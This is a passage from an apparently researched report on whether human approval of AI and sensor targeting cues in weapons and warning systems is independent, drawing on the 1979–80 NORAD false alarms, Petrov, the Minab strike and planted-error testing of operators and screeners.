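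Confidence ratings raise the same difficulty. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its confidence rating was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the figures, blamed its training data. If a report described that 90% as "high confidence", readers could not tell whether the rating came from the program or from an analyst who had looked at the evidence.

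## Ways to give the approver separate evidence

To catch a fault in the machine's data, an approver needs evidence from another source, such as a different sensor, another unit or a public record. Separate evidence takes money and time to get, and it helps only if the same fault hasn't affected it.

### A second kind of sensor

In the invented drone campaign, the thermal camera couldn't distinguish 970 launchers from 30 crane trucks under tarpaulins. An operator who refused one in ten strikes prevented 3 on trucks and 97 on launchers. Suppose the drone also carries a radar that shows the shape under the cloth but misidentifies 10% of each kind. If she refuses whenever the radar image looks like a truck, she still prevents 97 strikes on launchers but now prevents 27 of the 30 on trucks, without being any more skilled or sceptical than before.

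A second thermal camera wouldn't give the approver separate evidence, because the trucks and launchers give off the same heat. The new sensor has to measure a physical property other than heat.

The programme could also feed the radar data to the classifier, which might filter out the same 27 trucks before the operator saw them. That may be the better choice if she is short of time. But the radar would then no longer be separate evidence for her, because the trucks that still reached her would be the ones the radar had also misidentified.

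The US system for detecting a nuclear missile attack is the classic example of two-sensor confirmation. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how it worked. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor. Some minutes later, ground radars tracked the missile as a solid object. The military called this "dual phenomenology".

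Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a rocket motor in infrared, but they don't produce a radar echo like a missile's. Radars produce different false alarms. In October 1979, a radar picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported a missile launched from a submarine. The rocket body had no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

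Officers needed this cross-check often. They held 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Suppose that all 78 conferences in 1979 came from false satellite alarms, that the radars produced ten false alarms of their own that year, and that a radar alarm counts as confirmation if it follows a satellite alarm within 15 minutes. If the two kinds of false alarm are unrelated, a false radar alarm would appear to confirm a false satellite alarm about once in 45 years.

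That figure leaves out faults in the equipment behind the sensors, which mattered more. Officials at NORAD, the US-Canadian headquarters that analysed the sensor data, told the senators that a computer or communications fault might send false information two or three times a year. A second sensor also can't reveal a missile's purpose. In March 1980, Soviet forces launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands for training, and one of them set off a high-level conference even though the sensors were working.

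Waiting for confirmation also leaves less time to respond. An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, and the radars could detect it only several minutes after launch. A missile from a nearby submarine allowed far less warning. Requiring two sensors to agree also rejects more valid targets, as a second veto does.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. The Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) attributes the false alarm to software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers. The software got into the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused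 for lack of money.

The same attack appeared simultaneously at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which a president could command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch.

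Three headquarters had matching screens, but this confirmed nothing because one computer had supplied them all. The simulation was presumably realistic too, so an officer could not have dismissed it from the pattern alone. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers reviewed the raw data from the warning sensors and found no launches. They did the same during another false alarm the following June.

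That alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, where staff had no sign of any launch. SAC's bomber crews started their engines anyway, as a precaution. SAC's display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Later the Pentagon's display showed missiles launched from submarines.

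Investigators traced the fault to a chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, for three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow any pattern expected of an attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The second and third reasons depended on how this particular chip failed, and wouldn't have helped against a fault that sent every post the same plausible attack data, as happened in November.

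The satellites and the main radar for submarine missiles sent their data straight to each command post as well as to NORAD, so officers could compare the direct data with NORAD's version. These direct links mattered more than the difference between infrared and radar, which did not expose the error because neither type of sensor had made a mistake. The radars that tracked intercontinental missiles reported only to NORAD, so when SAC's screen showed intercontinental missiles, its only direct evidence against them came from the satellites.

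Until June, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of an attack. After that, under most conditions, he first had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's. Engineers also gave NORAD a display of what it was sending to the other posts, which it had no way of knowing before.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the people in the system had correctly evaluated false information and prevented any irrevocable action. Harold Brown, the US Secretary of Defense, also reassured President Carter that "human safeguards" would work. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor, was less confident. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, he pointed out that a false alarm might have had worse consequences during Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

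Such a coincidence was plausible, since the Soviet training launches in March came only eleven weeks before the chip failed. If the launches and the failure had happened on the same night, the sensors would have shown real missiles, and the officers would have lost their best reason for rejecting the warning. The June case is good evidence that trained people can reject a false warning when a separate source clearly contradicts it, but we can't infer from it how they would do without such a source.

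### What Stanislav Petrov knew

Keating suggests that people who want a "human in the loop" for nuclear weapons are presumably thinking of someone like Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre when a new satellite warning system reported an intercontinental missile launched from the United States, followed by four more. He judged the reports to be false and waited for corroboration, which never came. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the false alarms.

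Petrov later gave several reasons for his doubt. He expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. The Soviet ground radars had also not detected anything.

Only the radars provided separate physical evidence about what was happening that night. A ground radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so in the first few minutes the radars would have detected nothing even during a real attack. The lack of detections became evidence against an attack only after missiles should have come into view.

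Petrov's distrust of the new system was a good reason to give its alarm less weight, but it would have applied equally to a correct alarm. His expectation about the size of an attack was more useful. It didn't come from the satellites, so sunlight could not affect it, and it counted against this alarm in particular. But it could not distinguish a false alarm from a small real attack. The crew of the USS Vincennes also trusted their expectations over their equipment, but those expectations were wrong.

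When Petrov first doubted the alarm, he was relying mostly on background knowledge and judgement, and the radars gave his doubt stronger support as time passed. He is an excellent example of a person who didn't defer to a machine, but a weaker example of a check with separate evidence. His decision also can't show how many other officers in his position would have made the same one.

### Information from outside the weapon

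A weapon operator may be able to get separate evidence from somebody who already has it, without a new sensor. For example, the radar of an air-defence battery protecting an airfield might pick up an object that is descending quickly and doesn't answer IFF. The battery's computer labels the object a missile, and the operator has a minute to decide. From what she has seen so far, she thinks a missile and a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder are equally likely.

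A wider air picture would show the operator what other radars have tracked. If one of them has followed the object in level flight for ten minutes, it is very unlikely to be a missile launched a minute ago. This evidence doesn't depend on the battery's radar or the aircraft's transponder. But she needs the other unit's measurements, not just its label. If that unit copied the label "missile" from her own battery, her battery's error will look like confirmation.

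The link also has to work, and the approver has to know whether it does. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had no such link. An empty space on a shared map might mean that no friendly aircraft is there or that the connection has failed, so the display should show whether the connection is working.

Flight plans depend even less on the battery's equipment, since they are written before takeoff. Suppose an object is equally likely to be a returning friendly aircraft or a missile, and that 80% of such aircraft match a planned route and time, but only 5% of missiles would match one by chance. A match then raises the chance that the object is friendly to about 94%, while the lack of a match raises the chance that it is a missile to about 83%.

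Flight plans still leave some risk. Aircraft return early, late or damaged, and an enemy who learns the routes can fly along them. Somebody also has to keep the plans current and get them to every battery, which is hard when the units belong to different services or countries.

A call to another unit takes longer, and its value depends on what that unit can see. SAC's call to NORAD in June 1980 provided separate evidence because the faulty chip affected only outgoing messages and NORAD's own displays were correct. In November 1979, the same call would have reached people looking at the same simulated attack, who could have helped only by checking the underlying sensor data. Operators should therefore know in advance which units share equipment or data with theirs.

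The operator can also avoid revealing what answer she expects by asking the other unit "What do you have at this position?" instead of "Can you confirm the missile?"

Hart and Goldwater recommended a similar separation at the highest level. They thought the people who decide whether the country is under attack should not also manage the response. Everyone they asked agreed, though they admitted there had been little formal study of the question.

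### Recording a verdict before the cue appears

The operator may still interpret separate evidence to fit a label she has already seen. One remedy is to hide the label until she has examined the object and recorded her own verdict.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* with 150 people from Spain, who judged whether defendants in three criminal cases were guilty. For each case, participants read seven witness statements that all pointed the same way and received an assessment that supposedly came from an AI system. In the last case, the assessment contradicted the statements. One group gave their own verdicts before seeing the assessment, and the other group gave theirs afterwards. Both groups also had to confirm or modify the assessment while it was on the screen.

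| Right answers in the case with the wrong assessment | Own verdict first | AI assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdict, with no assessment on the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision to confirm or modify the assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged first were much more accurate, but they lost most of that advantage once they saw the wrong assessment and could change their answer. The number with the right answer fell from 49 of 74 to 32, and the remaining difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others got all three misleading cases right when the assessment was on the screen. Neither experiment rules out a modest benefit, but both count against relying on a first judgment that people can revise.

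Agudo and colleagues review two earlier experiments with more encouraging results. In one, people estimated whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial, and they were most accurate when they made one estimate before seeing the algorithm's and another afterward. In the other, people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who judged before seeing the AI's answer did better when the AI was wrong, though it still influenced them somewhat.

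A person who answers first and can then revise her answer can have good reason to change it to match that of a system that is usually right. The participants in Holbrook's drone simulation also answered before they received the robot's answer, and they still reversed most of the answers that differed from the robot's.

However, few participants in Agudo's first experiment adopted the AI's wrong answer. They could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 agreed with the AI and 32 chose the right answer, which leaves 32 who chose "medium", an option that a consent switch doesn't offer. If doubtful operators held their fire, the equivalent wrong-approval rate would be about 14%, but if they all fired, it would be 57%. A rule for what to do when in doubt could therefore matter more than the order of judgement, though holding fire would also lose valid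 targets.

(The participants were members of the public who were reading witness statements, so these percentages can't be carried over to a weapon.)

To keep the benefit of having the operator judge first, the programme has to let that verdict affect whether the shot is fired. If the verdict differs from the classifier's label, the system could block the shot until a third person has reviewed the case. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which a person judges first, the AI gives a second opinion, and an outside auditor or committee settles disagreements. The third person needs to see the evidence, because if she learns only that a very accurate system disagrees with one operator, she will probably side with the system.

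This procedure removes deference, but the operator and the model still rely on the same evidence. If the first verdict were binding, the operator in the earlier example would approve about 11.5 of 100 wrong cues, instead of the estimated 21 or 58 when the cue can change her answer. But no matter when she judges, she will still approve any wrong cue that looks exactly like a valid target in the only picture.

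It also deprives her of some of the cue's help, because she must examine each object without the label. Even a bare box around an object reveals that the classifier found something there. The programme could mix in objects the classifier hasn't flagged, but adding one for every real cue would double her work. In Agudo's first experiment, people who judged first were also less accurate when the AI was right (35.1% got both of those cases right, against 63.2%), but this difference did not appear in the second experiment.

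Simpler measures, such as warnings, seem to do little while the operator can see the AI's recommendation. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified samples by their proportion of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI was consistently wrong about one kind of sample. People misclassified 35% of those samples with the AI, 32% with the AI and a warning that it could make mistakes, and only 4% without the AI.

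A programme also cannot assume that operators will at least correct the worst mistakes. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants could adjust an algorithm's estimates of other people's performance. They adjusted 64% of the estimates with smaller errors and 60% of those with the largest, and the adjustments they made to the worst estimates were smaller.

### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

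Another program can check a target. After the strike on the school in Minab, US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a Bloomberg report from 22 September relayed in The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use.

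Central Command also added more intelligence from public sources and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. A source quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* said the new tools look for "factors that would disqualify a target" and for inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed.

Searching for reasons not to strike is useful because it can turn up evidence that a search for targets misses. A program that measures how much an object looks like a launcher may ignore a crane hook that another program would find by looking for what else the object could be. But two programs that use the same data will share any fault in them, and they can make similar mistakes even when the data are sound.

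For Maven, it therefore matters whether the new check uses new data or the same records. The public reports mention both. Reassessing the underlying intelligence sounds like rereading existing records, while open-source intelligence is new data. The reports don't describe the software in enough detail to show how much each contributes, but the Minab case suggests what different checks could have found.

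| Possible check | What it reads | Could it have exposed the error at Minab? |
|---|---|---|
| Look for contradictions between records | Existing records | Only if it had access to the separate tool that held the analyst's 2019 remark |
| Flag old records | Dates of existing records | It could have prompted another look, but the same warning would have applied to many other targets |
| Search websites, social media and business listings | New data from outside the military | Probably, because the school had a website |
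| Compare old satellite images with a current one | New data, if the latest image is recent | Probably, because the walls and playground were visible |

According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is puzzling, because a commercial image from 2018 already showed a football pitch and play markings. If that report is right, a program that re-examined the same images might also have missed the school because the images were too old.

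However, an enemy can change public data, for example by creating a website for a nonexistent school to protect a weapons depot. Doubts raised by public data should therefore lead to another check, such as a recent photograph, rather than automatic removal of the target.

Software that flags too many targets creates more work than reviewers can handle. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned targets are wrong, and a program flags 8 of them along with 5% of the valid ones. Reviewers would have about 58 flagged targets to check, of which roughly one in seven would be wrong. At 15 minutes each, that would take less than 15 hours, compared with 250 hours to check every target. A program that flagged most of the list would save little time.

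People may also start to treat the absence of a warning as approval. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, and the new functions make that expectation more reasonable. Suppose reviewers working alone would catch 5 of the 10 wrong targets. If they keep checking as carefully and their misses are unrelated to the program's, the two together catch 9. If they stop checking and rely on the program, they catch 8, which is still more than 5. But if the program detects only 4 and the reviewers stop checking, the process is less safe than it was without the program.

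An objection is most useful to an approver if she can check it. A low score gives her little to check, but "a business directory lists a primary school at this address" points her to evidence she can examine. The objection must also block the strike until somebody answers it. Commanders reportedly set aside warnings about old data before Minab, so another alert they could dismiss might have made no difference.

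Maven can't correct the military's official databases. If it finds that a naval facility is now a school, a person still has to update the record, or the same error can reach the next planner. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another such strike. There are no public figures on how many wrong targets the revised system has caught.

### When there is no time or no second source

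A crew defending a ship may have one radar and ten seconds to decide, so they might reasonably object that requiring separate evidence would leave them unable to defend themselves.

But they can still fire, and a consent rule can still serve authority and accountability. If the operator has no separate evidence and nobody has measured how many wrong cues she catches, the safety estimate should count all 100 wrong cues as wrong engagements. She may stop a few, but the programme shouldn't rely on that to justify a less reliable classifier.

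The programme then has to reduce the risk another way. It could tighten the criteria for a hostile label, or restrict the weapon to areas where friendly and civilian traffic is rare. It could also gather separate evidence before the emergency, by testing each aircraft's transponder after take-off, agreeing safe routes, or marking protected buildings on a map. None of these measures uses any of the crew's ten seconds.

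Crews can sometimes save time by taking steps they can undo while they wait for a second source. In June 1980, SAC's crews started their engines on unconfirmed information, which Hart and Goldwater considered prudent, but nobody sent them to attack. A ship's crew could point a sensor at an unidentified object and prepare a missile while somebody looked for separate evidence. This is safe only if preparing the missile can't also fire it. In Hawley's account of the Karbala shootdown, an order to make the launchers ready was enough to fire a missile.

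Time pressure can also come from earlier choices. Bruce Blair, a nuclear command expert cited by the National Security Archive, argued that US planners weakened the safeguard of waiting for confirmation when they adopted an option to launch missiles during an attack. Some deadlines are even easier to avoid. The target in Minab was a fixed building that did not have to be bombed within ten seconds, so the planners could have left it off the first day's list until somebody had looked at a recent photograph.

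## How to test whether consent is independent

A programme can measure its operators' wrong-approval rate by planting known wrong cues in a realistic trial. To find out how much of that rate the cue causes, it also needs a comparable group who judge the same objects without the cue.

### A trial with planted wrong cues

1. Collect the wrong cues. The best ones are mistakes that the classifier has really made, because those tend to fall on objects that people also find hard. If testers simply put the label "missile launcher" on a crane truck in plain view, they learn only how operators treat absurd labels. Where real mistakes are too few, testers can write false labels for objects of similar difficulty and attach the kind of score that the classifier usually gives.
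2. Mix the wrong cues with correct ones, as close as possible to the proportion expected in service.
3. Divide the operators into two groups at random. All of them should have used the system long enough to trust it as much as a working crew does.
4. Show one group the objects with their cues. Give the other group the same objects, time limits and side duties, but no labels, scores or rankings. A plain marker can tell them which object to judge, provided that it also appears on objects the classifier ignored.
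5. Record every decision to engage or hold fire, including those on valid targets. An operator who refused everything would approve no wrong cues, but nobody would want her at the console.

Neither the operators nor the instructors beside them should know which cues are wrong, since an instructor's pause could give the answer away.

In an invented example, each group judges 60 objects that have wrong cues:

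| Group | Invalid objects engaged | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | 6 of 60 | 10% | 3.8% to 20.5% |
| With the cue | 33 of 60 | 55% | 41.6% to 67.9% |

(If testers repeated the trial many times, at least 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.)

The difference is 45 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 29 to 58, so chance is a very poor explanation for it. Both groups had the same pictures and the same time and differed only in the cue, so the comparison isolates deference to the cue.

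The result also matches "high dependence" in the nuclear industry's formulas, which give (1 + 0.10)/2, or 55%. Operators without the cue correctly refused 54 objects and operators with it refused 27, so the cue removed half of the correct refusals. The interval for that share runs from about 33% to 63%, which includes only one of the handbook's five levels, "high" (50%). Sixty wrong cues are therefore enough to identify the level of dependence, but not to estimate a precise rate.

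The safety estimate should use the whole 55%, but splitting it into 10% and 45% helps in choosing a remedy. Hiding the label until the operator has recorded a binding verdict could remove most of the 45 points but none of the 10.

After long use of the system, both groups may have learned to make the classifier's mistakes, which would raise the figure for the group without the cue. Testers who suspect this can add a third group of equally skilled operators who have never used the system.

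### A separate trial for shared evidence

When glare hides the red cross on a lorry's roof, operators engage the lorry with or without the cue. The difference in engagement rates between the two groups is then close to zero, and someone who looked only at that difference could mistake it for evidence that consent is independent.

To test for shared evidence, testers have to make the sensor data themselves misleading. They can park a crane truck under a tarpaulin, switch off a friendly aircraft's transponder, or leave an outdated entry in a copy of the target database. The fault should enter where it would in service, so that it reaches the classifier and the operator by the usual route. Some groups of operators then get a separate source of evidence and others don't. The last three rows here extend the invented example:

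| What the operators had | Invalid objects engaged, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Clear picture, no cue | 6 |
| Clear picture, wrong cue | 33 |
| Degraded picture, no cue | 45 |
| Degraded picture, wrong cue | 54 |
| Degraded picture, wrong cue, radar data from another unit | 12 |

Degrading the picture adds 39 wrong engagements before anyone sees a cue. The cue adds only 9 more, because few correct refusals remain for it to change. Testers who compared only the results with and without the cue might conclude that operators hardly deferred, even though they approved 90% of the wrong cues. The radar data prevent 42 of the 54 wrong engagements, far more than even the most successful training against deference could.

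The degraded pictures have to include valid targets too. Operators who hold fire whenever a picture is blurred will do well on the invalid objects, but the commander also needs to know how many real launchers they would fail to engage.

### How many wrong cues are enough

Operators who approve none of the planted wrong cues may still have a wrong-approval rate above zero. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of no approvals in n independent trials would be 0.95^n. That chance first drops below 5% at n = 59, so 59 wrong cues with no approvals support a rate below 5% at 95% confidence. For a rate below 1%, the same calculation with 0.99 requires 299 wrong cues with no approvals.

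A good crew can easily fail such a test. Operators with a true rate of approving wrong cues of 1% would approve at least one of 59 about 45% of the time. If testers use 93 wrong cues instead, they can allow one approval, and the same operators would pass about 76% of the time. Testers must fix the number of cues beforehand, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding cues until the result looks good enough.

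These numbers also hold only if each decision is unrelated to the others, which isn't true when the same people make many of them. Suppose one crew in ten approves every wrong cue and the rest approve none, so the rate across the force is 10%. Testers who show 59 wrong cues to a single crew have a 90% chance of seeing no approvals and reporting a rate below 5%. If they show one wrong cue to each of 59 crews, that chance is about 0.2%.

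Most cases lie between these extremes. To estimate how many separate decisions a set of repeated ones is worth, statisticians divide the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per crew and ρ (rho) is the correlation between decisions by the same crew. If six crews each received ten of the 60 wrong cues in the example, and ρ was 0.3, the 60 cues would be worth only about 16 separate ones. The interval around 55% would then run from about 32% to 76%, and would be somewhat wider once the testers allowed for having only six crews.

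Repeated pictures have the same drawback. Sixty photographs of one crane truck test whether operators recognise that truck.

### A measure of the operator's responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to express a person's part in a joint decision as a single number. They define her responsibility as the share of the uncertainty in the final action that the machine's output leaves unexplained:

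responsibility = H(action | machine's output) ÷ H(action).

H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. H(action | machine's output) is the uncertainty that remains about the operator's action once you know the machine's output. She scores 0% if she always follows the classifier, because no uncertainty remains, and 100% if her action is unrelated to its output, because all the uncertainty remains.

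That sounds like a measure of independence, and in one sense it is. But independence from the label is worth nothing unless her answer depends on the object. Take 1,000 objects, of which 200 are valid targets, and a classifier that labels 90% of each kind correctly. It gives correct cues for 180 targets and wrong cues for 80 other objects. If the weapon fires only on cues that the operator approves, three invented operators would do as follows:

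| Operator | Valid targets engaged | Invalid objects engaged | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every cue | 180 | 80 | 0% |
| Judges for herself, wrong on 5% of each kind | 171 | 4 | 35% |
| Tosses a coin | 90 | 40 | 47% |

The coin-tosser scores highest because nobody can predict her answer to a cue. Yet 31% of her engagements are wrong, the same share as for the operator who approves everything. She halves wrong engagements only by halving all engagements, and switching the weapon off on alternate days would have the same effect.

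In Douer and Meyer's own model of a weapon, the operator may also engage objects that the classifier has not flagged. In that model, the operator who decides by coin toss would score 100% and engage 400 invalid objects, five times as many as if she had obeyed the classifier.

A low score doesn't prove deference either. If an operator and a classifier worked in separate rooms and neither ever made a mistake, their answers would always match, and she would score 0%.

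The measure makes more sense under Douer and Meyer's assumptions. Their operator is rational, knows how good the machine is and weighs its output correctly, so her contribution grows with how much she can add to that output. They calculate that such an operator's responsibility falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is. The model even allows the operator and machine to observe unrelated properties of the target, such as its optical and electromagnetic signatures. An operator who relies on the same camera as the classifier would have less to add.

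Real people depart from those assumptions. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked 60 students to sort rectangles into "intact" and "defective" by length, with a red or green light as advice. For half of the students, the lengths overlapped so much that their own sensitivity was 1.0. When the light's sensitivity was 2.3, the best policy for these students was to follow it nearly always, which would have made their responsibility 12%. Their measured responsibility was 46%. Their sensitivity with the light was only 2.0, so their extra influence on the outcome consisted largely of mistakes, and they would have done better to copy the light.

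The score is therefore a reasonable measure of how much the operator affects what happens, and if it is close to zero, the people running the programme should ask what purpose she serves. But a safety argument depends on whether she refuses the cues that are wrong, which can only be tested with the planted errors.

### Why frequent planted errors flatter the operators

A trial takes a long time if wrong cues are as rare in it as in service. If one cue in 100 is wrong, a trial with 59 wrong cues needs 5,900 cues, or about 49 hours of work at 30 seconds each. A trial with 299 wrong cues needs about 249 hours. Testers will be tempted to make every second cue wrong, which would cut the shorter trial to about an hour.

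Research on visual search suggests that this would give a misleadingly good result. People miss things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

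This is partly because people stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer of the objects in each image and are quicker to answer that no target is present. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, trained radiologists and airport security officers are also affected.

For a weapon operator, the rare event is a wrong cue. If the figures carried over, operators would approve 7% of the wrong cues in a trial where half of all cues were wrong, and the same operators would approve 30% of them in service. The size of the effect may well differ, because checking a label is not the same task as searching a cluttered picture, but the direction is probably the same. An operator who has just caught three false labels will examine the next one with more care than an operator who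 has seen 300 correct ones in a row.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, measured how planted targets affect the detection of rare ones. Students searched for a letter T or O among similar letters, and the researchers added trials that always contained one of the two. They scored only the ordinary trials, where targets stayed rare. In the last experiment, students found 68.7% of the rare targets without the planted trials and 74.4% with them. The gain appeared even when nobody told the students which trials were planted or how they had done, so Becker and colleagues attribute it mainly to a belief that targets had become more common.

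The gain was also narrow. For the letter that made up 80% of the planted targets, detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. So a trial with many crane trucks mislabelled as launchers may make operators very good at catching that error but no better at catching others, such as mislabelled buses.

Frequent planted errors can also make people too suspicious. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the search for rare targets, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. That method also produced more false alarms. For a weapon operator, a false alarm means refusing a valid target, so a trial with too many planted errors may overstate both how many wrong strikes her veto prevents and how many valid ones it blocks.

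The best remedy is to keep wrong cues rare and spread them over many crews. If 59 crews each work through 100 cues in 50 minutes, with about one wrong cue per crew, wrong cues are realistically rare and the decisions are nearly independent. The number of wrong cues should vary from crew to crew, or crews will hear from each other that every session contains exactly one. The trial would be large but not unreasonable, since roughly 60 Patriot units deployed for the 2003 war in Iraq. A programme with fewer crews could run the trial at several proportions of wrong cues, for example 50%, 10% and 2%, and measure how quickly the wrong-approval rate rises as wrong cues become rarer.

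### False threats in airport baggage

Airport security has planted errors in baggage screeners' work for many years. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts real threats at well below 1% of bags, which makes them even rarer than wrong cues in the invented campaign. A screener might work for years without seeing a real bomb, so her employer could not learn from ordinary work whether she would notice one.

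Threat image projection tests airport screeners by adding a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, managers at the Transportation Security Administration must review the scores every month. Officers who detect less than a secret target percentage of the planted images must take remedial training.

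Screeners' scores on planted images seem to reflect their ability to detect real threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The system added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. Screeners who found more of these images were also more likely to catch people whom the airport sent through the checkpoint with real prohibited items.

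Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted images per screener for scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than luck. For decisions about an individual, such as whether to retrain someone, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By the formula they use, 0.9 would take nearly 400 images. The images also had to be hard enough, because scores can't separate good screeners from poor ones if nearly everyone catches every image.

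The same result implies that a screener's decisions on any two planted images are only weakly correlated, at about 0.02. If the same held for crews, ten wrong cues for each of six crews would give as much information as about 50 independent cues, rather than 16. That is encouraging for small trials, but deference may vary more from person to person than the ability to spot a knife does, since one operator may check every label while another checks none. A programme should therefore estimate the correlation from its own crews.

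Making the planted images realistic is harder. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. An operator who learns to recognise planted cues by flaws in the image will score well without being any better at catching the classifier's mistakes.

A weapons programme can't copy the airport method directly, because an operator who is fooled by a planted cue presses the switch on a live weapon, whereas a screener who is fooled by a planted image only lets a harmless bag through. The programme would need a way to block that shot without ever blocking a real one. The operator might also hesitate over a real missile because she suspects a test. In November 1979, a simulated attack got into NORAD's regular warning display, which is a good reason to keep planted cues away from equipment that people may have to act on within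 minutes.

Testing with simulators or recorded missions is safer than testing in live operations. Testers could also use planned strikes, because their review takes hours or days. A tester could add a file that describes a school as a naval facility and see which reviewers object, as long as someone outside the review is certain to withdraw the file before anyone assigns a weapon.

### What US test guidance requires

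A weapons programme could easily repeat a mistake the TSA made in rating its body scanners. In March 2014, GAO found that the agency had not counted how well officers dealt with the anomalies that the scanners marked. GAO recommended that the TSA measure the technology and the officers together.

US military testers already have an instruction to look at both. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational testing, in which military testers try a system under realistic conditions, when the system uses AI or is autonomous. Testers must evaluate the AI model's interaction with the "human-machine team", and the test plan must include a strategy for doing so. Among other things, they have to consider:

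- how easy the system is to use, how accurate it is and how quickly it responds;
- how well users can predict and interpret what it does;
- whether there is "confidence between the user and the DoD system";
- whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended results;
- the instructions and resources that users receive.

The manual doesn't mention planted wrong cues, a comparison group without the cue, or a wrong-approval rate. Its requirement about unexpected behaviour comes closest, and a planted-error trial would be a good way to meet it. But testers could also meet it by freezing the screen or sending the drone off course and seeing whether the operator notices. The operator may approve a wrong label in the usual red box because it doesn't look unexpected.

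Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether an operator's consent is independent. If 1% of cues are wrong and an operator who fully trusts the system approves every cue, she and the classifier together are right 99% of the time, even though she has caught none of the errors.

Other parts of the manual would make a planted-error trial easier to run. The manual requires testers to hold back a set of test data that the developers never see. That set must allow for erroneous inputs and include examples unlike the training data, so it could supply both the wrong cues and the misleading sensor data. The manual also provides for quantitative assessments of operators' thinking and physical state.

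However, it concentrates on supervised learning, the method used to train a classifier on labelled pictures, and excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. It therefore does not cover a chatbot that writes an intelligence report, like the one about the Chinese ship.

The Department of Defense has also published more detailed guidebooks on the earlier testing done during development, including the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a companion on autonomous systems (2025). According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, and guidebooks describe how to do it. A guidebook could recommend planted errors, but a binding rule would belong in a manual or an instruction.

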